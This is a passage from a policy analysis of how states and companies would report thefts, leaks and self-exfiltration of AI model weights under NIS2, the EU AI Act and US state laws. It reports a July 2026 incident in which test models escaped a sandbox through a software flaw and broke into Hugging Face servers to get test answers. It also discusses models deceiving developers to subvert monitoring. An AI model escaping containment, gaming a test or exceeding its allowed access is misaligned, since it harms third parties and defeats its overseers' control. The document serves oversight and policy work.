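# Cross-border cyber incident notification as a model for reporting thefts and leaks of AI weights

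## What a weight breach is and what notifying other states would involve

In cross-border incident notification, the authorities of one country tell those of another about an event that may harm people there. States do this for nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and some cyber attacks, though their obligation to do so varies widely. They have no such arrangement for the theft or leak of an advanced AI model. If an intruder copied a California developer's best model, no treaty would oblige the United States to tell Japan or Brazil, even though the copy could be used to attack either country.

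The closest thing to a ready channel for notifying other states is the one used for cyber incidents. A model theft will often be a network intrusion, and the officials who handle intrusions already exchange reports with their counterparts abroad. How well that channel would suit a theft or leak of weights depends first on what the developer has lost.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, which together determine how it responds to any input. The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for an early study of how to protect weights. It focused on weights because nearly everything expensive about making a model goes into producing them, and it cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights needs only hardware to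 run the model on and its architecture, the layout of the network into which the numbers fit, which a thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens from a copy. The figures are dated, but they show why someone would steal a model instead of paying to train one.

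After a weight breach, the developer still has its model and its customers may notice nothing, but it has lost control over who else runs the model. Restoring from a backup doesn't return that control. In a typical cyber incident, such as a ransomware attack that locks a hospital's records, the worst is usually over once the hospital has restored the records and the service is running again. The developer also can't make a stolen model file worthless, as a company can with a stolen password by changing it. When criminals broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, in October 2026, the firm began revoking the compromised credentials, as Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

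A thief also escapes many of the developer's safeguards, because these are separate from the model itself. OpenAI (2026) reports running an internal test of hacking ability without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. Anyone with a stolen copy can permanently run it without such classifiers, and can retrain it to remove any remaining refusals.

A stolen model is most dangerous early on, before newer models overtake it. Weights are also large, terabytes for a frontier model by RAND's estimate, which makes an unauthorised transfer easier to spot. For a while, the only stolen copy might sit on a rented server in a third country, where the police could still seize it. Once the holder has made further copies elsewhere, a warning to other states can only help them prepare.

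### Theft, leak, self-copying and distillation

A weight breach is any unauthorised copying or release of a model's weights. The most familiar kind is theft by an outside intruder or an employee. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software and bribing staff to breaking in with weapons, and found real-world precedents for the vast majority. A thief normally wants secrecy, so other governments are unlikely to learn of the loss unless somebody tells them.

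When weights leak publicly, such as on a file-sharing site, every government can read about it in the news. A formal notice is then worth sending only if it adds information missing from the news, such as which version leaked and what that version can do.

A model could also copy itself by moving its own weights to a machine outside the developer's control. An incident in July 2026 made this less hypothetical. OpenAI was testing several models, including an unreleased research prototype, in an environment without direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software that fetched code packages, used it to reach the internet, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain the answers to the test. OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted the prototype. Its July statement does not address whether any weights left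 its systems. The commentary *…but have the weights left the server?* calls on the company to demonstrate that none did, while granting that such an escape "doesn't seem all that likely". OpenAI's finding that the models were fixated on the test answers is also evidence against it. Still, nobody outside the company can check, including a foreign government.

The term weight breach excludes distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of another. RAND counted distillation among its 38 methods because its study included "mimicry" of weights, and American agencies treat it as a serious threat. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes an advisory that names six firms based in China. Distillation is better kept separate for notification because no file leaves the developer, the developer can close the accounts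 responsible, and the result is a different model whose abilities somebody would have to measure afresh.

As of December 2026 there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an intruder stealing a frontier developer's own weights. By 2024, however, RAND had counted at least one permanent leak, and perhaps a second, of a model that ranked among the best of its time, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The closest recent case involves Fireworks AI, which hosts other firms' models but is not a frontier developer. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the company found that intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts.

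The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. RAND noted that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone finds them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Writing about the July incident, the Californian broadcaster KQED pointed out that no law then required public disclosure of such events, and that other developers' silence did not mean they had had no such incidents.

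### Five steps from detection to use

Another state can benefit from a warning only if five things happen in order: the developer detects the breach, the developer reports it to an authority in its own country, that country's government decides to tell other states, a message reaches them through some channel, and they do something useful with it.

All the other steps depend on detection, which can be slow even when the cause lies inside the company. In the July incident, OpenAI did not notice for days that its models had escaped, according to *…but have the weights left the server?*. By the time the two companies made contact, Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its side and begun reconstructing it. The first party to know may therefore be someone other than the developer, possibly in another country.

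NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the American standards agency, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. It describes incident reporting as formal, typically one-way notice from industry to a designated authority within a fixed period after the event. Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions. A warning from one state to another fits neither description well, because a particular event prompts it, as with a report, but it passes between governments that have no authority over each other.

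The slides advise against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, but the EU's NIS2 Directive requires a first warning within 24 hours of a company becoming aware of a significant incident. The Fireworks case shows the risk of early notice. Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials on 6 October and began telling customers the next day. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, reported that Fireworks said in this first notice that it had found no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. A month later the company said that intruders had reached both. A government that passed the first notice abroad would have wrongly reassured other states that the models and datasets were safe. The case is a stronger argument for requiring corrections than for avoiding early notice.

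Only the government can decide whether to tell other states, and it will have reasons to hesitate. A notice may reveal how its intelligence services traced the thief, or hurt a company it regards as a national asset. The state receiving the notice may be the thief, and even a friendly state that learns where a stolen copy is stored might prefer to take a copy for itself. Ordinary cyber incidents also raise the first two concerns, but other states would not want to steal a list of malicious server addresses.

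Security specialists have so far concentrated on the domestic part of the chain. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what the field should do first. Several of the authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services. The resulting ranking by importance put a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first, and sharing information and incidents second. The summary describes this sharing as taking place across AI labs, industry and government, and does not mention foreign governments.

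Sending a notification is harder than it sounds because it requires an office abroad that is staffed at night, is authorized to handle confidential material, and can tell a weight breach from a routine data leak. The cyber security field has spent decades building such offices, which is much of its appeal as a model.

The recipient's options depend on what the notice contains. Greig reports that Notion, a software company that used Fireworks, cut its systems off and deleted the data it held there after Fireworks alerted it in early November. A foreign government notified of a weight theft can't contain it in a comparable way. If the notice includes indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as file hashes or server addresses, the government can search its own networks for the same intruder. That helps against the next theft, but the government also needs to know what the model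 can do to prepare for misuse of the copy already taken. It could then speed up software repairs if the model is good at hacking, for example, or alert laboratories if it is good at biology. Cyber notices are well suited to sharing indicators of compromise but were not designed to describe a model's capabilities. More basically, according to the NIST slides, a duty to report does not substitute for the capacity to respond.

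### Who warns whom

International warnings go in three directions, and existing systems tend to specialise in one. The victim of a cyber attack may ask the state whose territory the attack came from to intervene. A state where a danger arises, such as a damaged reactor, may warn the countries that the danger could reach. Peers who face a common threat may warn one another, as national response teams do when they share traces of an intruder. Companies also do some of this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that maintains channels for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities but takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

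A weight breach puts the developer's home state in two of these positions at once. Suppose an intruder working through servers in the Netherlands copies the weights of an American model, and a criminal group later uses the copy against banks in Kenya. The United States is then a victim asking the Netherlands for help. It is also the country where the danger to Kenya arose, like a state with a leaking reactor, even though neither it nor the developer meant any harm.

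A victim can gain from reporting an incident, because the other state may shut down the servers or preserve evidence. The state of origin mostly stands to lose from notifying others, since it has to admit that a company under its supervision failed to protect something dangerous, and other states get the benefit. A government could therefore send the Dutch a prompt request, never notify Nairobi, and still follow ordinary cyber practice. The comparison with a reactor accident is also limited, because forecasters can predict roughly who is in the path of fallout, but the holder of a copied model can send it anywhere. The home state therefore cannot easily narrow down whom to warn.

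### Using a channel and copying its design

Two kinds of national institution receive cyber reports. A computer security incident response team (CSIRT, or CERT in some countries) is a technical body that helps victims recover. A regulator enforces a legal duty and can often impose penalties. Beyond the national level, there are three groups of notification regimes, for cyber, nuclear and health incidents. The cyber group includes the EU's NIS2 rules and CSIRT network, the United Nations' voluntary norms and contact directory, and the working relations between allied countries' response teams. The nuclear group is based on a 1986 convention on early notification of accidents, and the health group on the International Health Regulations.

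Calling any of these a template for weight breaches can mean two things. The first is using the channel as it stands, with a government sending its notice through the existing network and contacts under no new law. The practical questions are then whether the rules allow such a notice and whether the recipients can act on it. The second is copying the design, with its deadlines, staged reports and national contact offices, into a new agreement about AI. The present membership and legal scope then matter less than whether the mechanism would work for this kind of loss and whether states would join the agreement.

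The UN directory could carry a notice about stolen weights as soon as a government chose to send one, but it offers little to anyone drafting a duty to notify, because participation is voluntary. NIS2 has deadlines and a sequence of reports that a drafter could copy almost word for word, but the network that carries those reports does not include the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

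## When NIS2 obliges a company to report, and whether weight theft qualifies

The reporting duty in NIS2, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), centres on services that people depend on, such as electricity, hospitals and cloud computing. A company must report an incident if it is significant, and most tests of significance measure how badly a service has failed. Copying a model usually leaves the service running, so whether anyone has to report the theft depends on the developer's legal category, who owns the weights and who stores them.

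NIS2 is a directive, so it binds the EU's member states. A company has duties under it only once its country has transposed it into national law.

### Which companies have to report

Two annexes to NIS2 list 18 sectors and the types of organisation covered in each. Annex I contains 11 "sectors of high criticality", including energy, banking, health and digital infrastructure. Annex II adds seven more, including food, chemicals and research. The reporting duty applies to any organisation of a listed type that operates in the EU and is at least medium-sized, which broadly means 50 or more staff.

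AI developers are on neither list. A government can bring in a smaller organisation if, for instance, disruption of its service could seriously affect public safety. But the organisation must belong to a listed type, so a government can't add AI developers this way. Article 5 allows a member state to pass a stricter law that requires developers to report.

NIS2 covers Google because it sells cloud computing and runs a search engine, which are both listed types of service. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to their models, so NIS2 would cover them only if they fit a category that legislators designed for other businesses.

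Cloud computing is the category most likely to fit an AI developer. The directive defines it as a digital service that allows "on-demand administration" of, and broad remote access to, a scalable pool of shared computing resources. A developer's API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model, has most of these features: customers reach it from anywhere, they share the same chips, and their use can grow or shrink by the minute. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, supports this reading. Its *Recital 12*, as reproduced by Prighter, states that NIS2 applies to cloud models including "Software as a Service", where the customer uses a finished application over the internet. A hosted chatbot is software as a service in the ordinary sense.

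On-demand administration is harder to show. In *When is a cloud also legally a cloud?*, BvD, a German association of data protection officers, treats it as a condition that every cloud service must meet. The paper quotes a NIS2 recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding text, which gives the example of customers allocating themselves server time or storage without dealing with the provider. Somebody typing a question into a chatbot allocates nothing. A business that reserves a block of model capacity, or uploads data to train its own variant, comes much closer to this example. A developer with a large API business is therefore probably a cloud provider, while one that sold only a chatbot might not be.

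Annex II also covers "research organisations", whose primary goal is applied research or experimental development for commercial use. That description fits a company that trains frontier models, but one with millions of subscribers could argue that its primary goal is selling a service. The category affects which country has jurisdiction over the company and how the company judges whether an incident is significant.

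A developer doesn't come under NIS2 just by owning its data centre. *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* covers providers of data centre services, but a recital excludes in-house data centres that a company runs for its own purposes.

### Which country is in charge

Most organisations fall under the jurisdiction of the member state where they are established. Under Article 26 of NIS2, cloud providers, data centre providers and several other digital businesses fall under the single state where they have their main establishment in the EU, regardless of where their servers are. The main establishment is where the company mostly makes its decisions about cybersecurity risk. If it makes them outside the EU, the main establishment is where it carries out its cybersecurity operations or, failing that, its EU establishment with the most employees.

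A cloud provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative in a member state where it offers services, and it then falls under that state's jurisdiction. If it fails to appoint one, any member state where it provides services can take legal action against it. No equivalent rule applies to research organisations, so an American laboratory that counted only as a research organisation and had no EU establishment would not have to report.

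The law firm Ropes & Gray says in *NIS2 and GDPR reporting templates* that a cloud provider hit by ransomware must report to the authority of each relevant member state. This appears to conflict with Article 26, which puts a cloud provider under one state's jurisdiction. A corporate group may still file several reports if several of its companies have their own reporting duties.

### What makes an incident significant

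NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of services. Weights are data, and copying them without permission breaches their confidentiality. The definition doesn't require an outside attacker, so it also covers an employee leaking the weights or a model copying itself. If the company stops an attempted theft or leak in time, the event is a "near miss", and reporting it is voluntary.

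Whether a weight theft counts as significant is a harder question. Under Article 23(3), an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe operational disruption or financial loss for the company, or considerable damage to other people. Theft of a model that is good at hacking could plausibly harm a great many people. But Article 23(1) also describes a significant incident as one with a significant impact on the provision of the company's services. Paragraph 3 can be read as defining that impact, in which case potential harm to outsiders is enough. But if the impact on services is an additional condition, a theft that doesn't disrupt them may not qualify.

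*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) replaces this general wording with specific criteria for 11 types of digital business, including cloud and data centre providers. An incident is significant if it meets any one of these criteria. The table applies the main ones to a case where someone copies a cloud provider's model without interrupting its service.

| Criterion | Threshold | Copied weights, no outage |
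|---|---|---|
| Direct financial loss | More than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower | Probably met |
| Trade secrets | Exfiltration has occurred or could occur | Met if the secrets belong to the reporting company |
| Harm to people | A death or considerable damage to someone's health, actual or possible | Doubtful |
| Malicious access | Could cause severe operational disruption | Met only if the intruder could also disrupt the service |
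| Cloud outage | Complete for over 30 minutes, or partial for over an hour for 5% of EU users or 1 million, whichever is smaller | Not met |
| Compromised cloud data | Suspected malicious action affecting data "related to the provision" of the service | Unclear |

The trade-secret criterion fits weights best. EU law treats information as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it so. The weights of a closed model easily meet all three conditions, while those of a model that anyone can download do not. The criterion sets no minimum value and no minimum number of users. It also covers incidents that are "capable of causing" exfiltration, so a developer that finds an intruder in its weight storage need not prove that any files were taken.

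The provision's weakness is that it covers only secrets "of the relevant entity", the company with the duty to report. That includes a developer's own weights if the developer stores them and counts as a cloud provider but, read literally, excludes weights that belong to a customer or to another company in the same group.

If a theft doesn't qualify on other grounds, it may still qualify because of the financial loss it causes. The developer can count forensic and legal fees, compensation to customers and lost revenue, but not fines or the cost of improving its security afterwards. It also can't simply count the cost of training, because it still has the model. For a frontier developer, the investigation alone would probably cost more than €500,000.

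The criterion on death and injury would have to be read very broadly to cover the theft of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The recital that explains the criterion gives examples such as an emergency service going offline or a data breach that affects someone's health, whereas the harm from a stolen model would depend on what the thief later did with it.

According to another recital of the Implementing Regulation, its criteria are exhaustive, apart from any stricter national rules. A cloud provider therefore can't use the directive's broad phrase about damage to others to decide that a theft is reportable, but a research organisation, which the regulation doesn't cover, must apply that phrase. Oddly, this gives research organisations the test that better captures the danger to outsiders, even though the rules on jurisdiction are weaker for them.

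National authorities can fill some of the gap. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, notes in *Incident Reporting* that member states may define specific details. Belgium has done so in the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *NIS2 Notification Guide* (2025), which extends the trade-secret criterion to other companies within NIS2, lowers the financial threshold for them to €250,000, and adds a criterion for any loss of intellectual property likely to jeopardise future revenue. A Belgian research organisation that lost a valuable model would find it hard to argue that the incident was not significant.

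The Belgian guide, however, also requires that the incident affect systems supporting one of the listed services, which excludes incidents on isolated systems unrelated to those services. A developer that qualifies as a cloud provider because of its API might keep an unreleased model on a separate training cluster that no customer can reach. The reporting duty may therefore be least likely to cover theft of the newest and most capable weights. The Implementing Regulation prevails over the guide where the two conflict, but whether they conflict on this point depends on how one reads Article 23.

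### When only the host has a duty

Developers often rent computing power. If a developer falls outside NIS2 but its host is a cloud or data centre provider, only the host can have a duty to report. The trade-secret criterion then fits the theft poorly, because the stolen secrets belong to the developer.

The host would have to apply the criterion on compromised data. For cloud and data centre providers, the Implementing Regulation counts an incident as significant if a suspected malicious action compromises the confidentiality of data "related to the provision of" the service. If malice is suspected, there is no minimum number of affected users. A customer's stored files are arguably such data, because storing them is the service. On a narrower reading, the phrase covers only the data the host needs to run its service, such as configurations and access keys. The broader reading seems more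 natural for a company whose business is keeping other people's files, but the text is ambiguous.

The host may also not know that a theft has happened. An intruder who steals an engineer's login can read the weights through an account authorized to read them, which looks to the host like a customer moving a large file. The host would then learn of the theft from the developer, if the developer chose to tell it. Even a well-informed host wouldn't know what the model could do, and could report only that someone had copied a file of a certain size at a certain time.

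### Deadlines and contents of the reports

The time limit for reporting starts when a company becomes aware of a significant incident. According to a recital of the Implementing Regulation, a company is aware once an initial assessment has given it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred. The company must carry out this assessment promptly, whether the first sign came from its own monitoring or from a customer, an authority or a journalist.

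Slow detection therefore doesn't breach the deadline. Under this rule, no time would have run during the days before OpenAI noticed its models' escape in July 2026. A developer with poor monitoring can report months after a theft and still be punctual, although NIS2 separately obliges companies to have adequate security measures. From the moment of awareness, Article 23 sets the following sequence:

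- Within 24 hours the company sends an early warning. Where applicable, this indicates whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could have a cross-border impact.
- Within 72 hours it sends an incident notification, which updates the warning and adds a first assessment of severity and impact, with indicators of compromise if it has any.
- If the authority requests one, it sends an intermediate report on the current status.
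- Within a month of the incident notification it sends a final report. This contains a detailed description, the likely threat or root cause, the measures taken and any cross-border impact. If the incident is still going on, a progress report takes its place, and the final report follows within a month of the company finishing its response.

The first two limits are maximums. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium expects a company to report as soon as it can and accepts waiting until the last hour only in special circumstances. It also wants the early warning kept short, so that writing it doesn't pull staff away from the incident.

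Because NIS2 reports are filed in stages, a company can correct an earlier report in a later one. If the NIS2 reporting period had started for Fireworks AI on 6 October 2026, its incident notification would have been due by 9 October and its final report about a month after that, and the final report could have included the correction to its first notice. Article 23 does not expressly require a company to correct an earlier statement as soon as it proves wrong, so an authority that wanted the correction sooner would have had to request an intermediate report.

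The Belgian guide defines "cross-border impact" as an impact in another EU country. A developer could reasonably tick that box for any stolen model, but the tick would not indicate danger to countries outside the EU, such as Kenya or Japan.

The CSIRT, or the regulator if the report went there, must also respond without undue delay, and where possible within 24 hours of the early warning. It gives initial feedback and, on request, advice on limiting the damage and further technical support, which can help a developer shut out an intruder. If it suspects a crime, it also explains how to report to the police.

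Companies often hesitate to report because they fear admitting fault. Under NIS2, "the mere act of notification" must not increase the company's liability, but a developer that reports a theft can still face penalties for the poor security that allowed it, and the contents of its report may prompt an inspection. The directive also treats failure to notify a significant incident as a serious infringement.

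### Common templates, and what they may leave out

Until recently each country had its own reporting form. On 26 May 2026 the NIS Cooperation Group, which brings together the member states, the Commission and ENISA, agreed common templates. According to the European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026), these harmonise the reporting fields, and the Commission plans an implementing act to make the templates mandatory in every member state. The announcement doesn't list the fields. Ropes & Gray wrote that summer that it was not yet known how much detail the templates would require or how companies would submit them.

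The templates must include at least the information Article 23 requires, and some of it is poorly suited to weight theft. An impact assessment naturally starts with the number of affected users and the length of the outage, which many of the Implementing Regulation's thresholds use, but both are zero for a silent theft. In a mitigation field, the developer would describe repairs to its own systems, but the lasting danger comes from a copy held elsewhere. Indicators of compromise can be reported for weight theft without difficulty.

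Article 23 doesn't require a company to state which version of a model the thief copied, what that version can do, whether the file was encrypted or whether the thief also obtained the code needed to run it. A company could include these details in its description of the incident. But without dedicated fields, it has to think to include them during a crisis, and officials have to know which questions to ask.

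The Commission has also proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would create a single entry point, run by ENISA, for reports required under several laws. It wouldn't bring AI developers into NIS2. The law firm Kennedys explains in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the proposal leaves the scope, thresholds and deadlines of the reporting duty unchanged.

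### Where national law stood in late 2026

Member states had until October 2024 to transpose NIS2. Belgium's law took effect on 18 October of that year, but others were much slower. In July 2026 the Commission referred Ireland to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to transpose the directive fully, as O'Keeffe (2026) reported in *Ireland to be referred to EU Court of Justice*. It also referred France, Spain and the Netherlands, according to Kitson (2026) in *Ireland faces EU financial sanctions over NIS2 delay*.

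Ireland's delay matters most here, because American technology companies often run their European business from Dublin. In late August, the professional services firm Aon said Ireland remained non-compliant, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026). Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* reports that the Irish cabinet has approved publication of a bill that would transpose the directive and give the National Cyber Security Centre a statutory basis. Companies will have no duty to report under the bill until it becomes law and its reporting rules take effect.

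### A theft from a US developer with an Irish subsidiary

Suppose a Californian developer sells API access to Europeans through a subsidiary in Dublin and runs its current model on servers it rents in Belgium. On a Monday, security staff in California see that someone used an engineer's login over the weekend to copy several terabytes from those servers. The service was not interrupted. By noon on Tuesday, the staff are reasonably certain that the thief has the weights.

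This example assumes that Ireland has transposed NIS2 and that the developer counts as a cloud provider. The first test for its main establishment is where it makes its security decisions, which is California, so that test doesn't identify a member state. If the developer has no security operations and no other office in the EU, the remaining test places its main establishment in Dublin. It must then send the Irish authorities an early warning by noon on Wednesday, an incident notification by noon on Friday, and a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning would say that the developer suspects a crime and that the incident could affect other member states. The developer may also have to report to the AI Office under the EU's AI Act.

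It is less clear which company must file the Irish report. EU law often treats a subsidiary as an establishment of its foreign parent. If the parent is the cloud provider, the weights are its own trade secret and the incident is plainly significant. If the provider is the Dublin subsidiary, which signs the contracts with customers, the stolen secret belongs to another company. The incident would then be significant only if it met the criterion for the subsidiary's own financial losses or the one for compromised data. The start of the reporting period is uncertain for the same reason. The California parent knew on Tuesday, but if nobody tells the subsidiary until Thursday, the subsidiary could argue that it became aware only then.

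As of August 2026, Ireland had not transposed NIS2 into national law, and the Court of Justice has long held that a government can't enforce an untransposed directive against a private company. The Implementing Regulation applies directly in every member state, but it only defines which incidents are significant. The duty to report them has to come from national law. Ireland has an older reporting duty for cloud providers, dating from the first NIS directive of 2016, but it may not fill the gap, because the Implementing Regulation repealed the EU rules that specified when their incidents were serious enough to report. The developer would therefore have a good chance of being within the law if it told the Irish authorities nothing.

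If the host's main establishment is in Belgium, Belgian law requires it to report once it knows that the login was stolen, on the broader reading of data "related to the provision of" its service. It would file an online form with the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, which doesn't require companies to log in and also has an emergency telephone line. If the host instead runs its European security from Dublin, Ireland has jurisdiction over both companies, even though the servers are in Belgium. In that case, possibly neither company has an enforceable duty under NIS2 to tell anyone.

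The US government might also prefer silence while it pursues the thief. NIS2 excuses companies from supplying information when disclosure would harm the essential security interests of a member state, but not when it would harm those of the United States. If the FBI asked a developer to keep quiet about a theft it was legally required to report in Ireland, the developer would have to choose between the request and its legal duty.

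The developer can avoid most of these questions by reporting voluntarily. Article 30 requires member states to accept voluntary reports of significant incidents from any organisation, including those outside the directive's scope, and a voluntary report can't impose new obligations on the sender. The authority follows the same procedure as for mandatory reports, though it may handle those first.

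## What AI-specific laws require, and who was told after the incidents of 2026

Under NIS2, an AI developer may have no reporting duty because it is the wrong kind of company. Laws written for AI avoid this problem by placing the duty on whoever develops the model. Reports go to an AI regulator or a state agency, which may understand the model better than a CSIRT but has fewer contacts among the people who respond to intrusions. These laws differ most on whether a developer must report a theft when it happens or only after someone has been harmed.

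### The five-day deadline in the EU

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The duties apply to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever its offices are, so they don't depend on whether OpenAI or Anthropic counts as a cloud company.

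The provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

The Act doesn't say how many days count as undue delay. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* does. It is part of a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed the whole Code. The time limit for a signatory's first report depends on what its model's involvement led to:

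- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks"
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The Code's glossary defines (self-)exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights or associated assets from secure storage, by the model itself or by "an unauthorised actor". The five-day limit therefore covers outside thieves, dishonest employees and models that copy themselves, even if nobody has been harmed. Because access is enough, a developer that finds an intruder in its weight storage may have to report before it knows whether any files were transferred.

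The wording fits a model copying itself better than it fits theft. If a thief copies a model, it's odd to say the model's "involvement" led to the breach, since the model was only the thing stolen. But a developer would struggle to avoid the duty on this ground, because the glossary expressly mentions unauthorised actors and signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose.

The Act itself gives a company that doesn't want to report a theft of weights a better argument. As reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, it defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Theft of weights is not on the list, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions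 priority over its own. A company that hasn't signed the Code, as Meta declined to do in 2025, could argue that a theft becomes reportable only when someone uses the copy to do damage. A signatory could hardly argue this, because it has committed to reporting thefts of weights within five days.

### What the AI Office would learn

A first report under the Code must give the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, and the evidence of its involvement. The company must also say what it has done in response and what it recommends the authorities do. If it lacks some of these facts, it files anyway and records what is missing. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the duty as one "to report what is known".

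For weight theft, the Code's list is better than the NIS2 list in two ways. The company has to identify the model, and a government could use the company's recommendations to decide which defences to strengthen first. The list doesn't cover what the model can do, but signatories submit a report on a model's risks and safeguards before release, so the AI Office should already have one for any released model, whereas a CSIRT would have no such information to begin with. However, the Code's list doesn't include indicators of compromise.

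The company must update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It then has 60 days to file a final report that analyzes the root cause. Under the glossary, an incident is resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to "rectify the harm, if possible" and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. No developer can rectify the loss of its weights, so the words "if possible" allow a company to close the case while the thief still has the copy. Other governments would probably want the updates to continue as long as the model remained dangerous.

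The Code also gives developers more time to report than NIS2 does. In the earlier example of a theft that the developer confirmed on a Tuesday, NIS2 would require an early warning by Wednesday, while the Code would allow until Sunday. Those four extra days matter a great deal if the only stolen copy is on a rented server that the police could seize. Five days is more reasonable for working out which version the thief took and what it can do.

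The Code also lets developers report later in "exceptional circumstances", a term its glossary doesn't define. A developer that the FBI had asked to stay silent could try to rely on this exception, whereas NIS2 has no exception for American security interests.

Article 73 of the AI Act creates a second reporting route, for high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The European Commission has published a separate template and draft guidance for it. The duty concerns harm from a particular system in use, so it is unlikely to apply to stolen weights.

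### Theft of an unreleased model

The most valuable model to steal is often one that the public can't use yet. The AI Act may not cover it, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before they are placed on the market.

On the narrow reading, a developer has no duty to report the theft of a model it is still training or testing. TNW reads Article 55 this way, saying its duties begin once a model is on the market. The text of Article 2(8) supports this reading, and so does the law's general design as a set of product rules.

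On the broad reading, the duty covers a model's whole life. Signatories to the European Commission's Code agree to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which under the Code includes development before a model goes on the market. The glossary also treats different versions of a model, including the most advanced and those with few or no safeguards, as one model for most purposes. Article 2(8) excludes research activity, but stealing a copy of a stored file is arguably not research.

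If the stolen model is a stronger version of a released model, the broad reading seems better, because the provider already has duties for the released model and the Code counts the versions together. If the stolen model is entirely new, the narrow reading is more convincing, since a voluntary code can't extend the scope of the Act. Once the developer released the new model, it would arguably have to report the earlier theft under the lifecycle wording, but months might have passed by then.

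OpenAI said its unreleased prototype was chiefly responsible for the July intrusion at Hugging Face, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. If Sol was already on the EU market, its part in the intrusion would give the duty to report a firmer basis. A theft of the unreleased model alone would lack that basis.

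### Three American laws that require harm first

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), by two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, compares the laws and finds that three of the four categories of incident require actual harm.

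One of those three covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, but only if death or bodily injury results. The other two cover loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. None of the three covers a theft that has not yet caused harm.

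The fourth category does not require harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that hid its own escape might qualify, but a theft by a person could not, however dangerous the stolen model.

The harm requirement makes the weight category almost useless as a warning. Suppose a criminal group steals a model in January and uses it in an attack that kills a hospital patient in October. The developer would have nothing to report for nine months. Even then, it would need to know that the attackers had used its model, and it can't monitor the machines running the stolen copy, so the police investigating the death would probably find out first.

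For incidents that qualify, California requires a report within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York requires one within 72 hours. California's law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

The RAISE Act was broader when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. It covered thefts of weights that had caused no actual harm, if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's.

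### The dispute over narrow triggers

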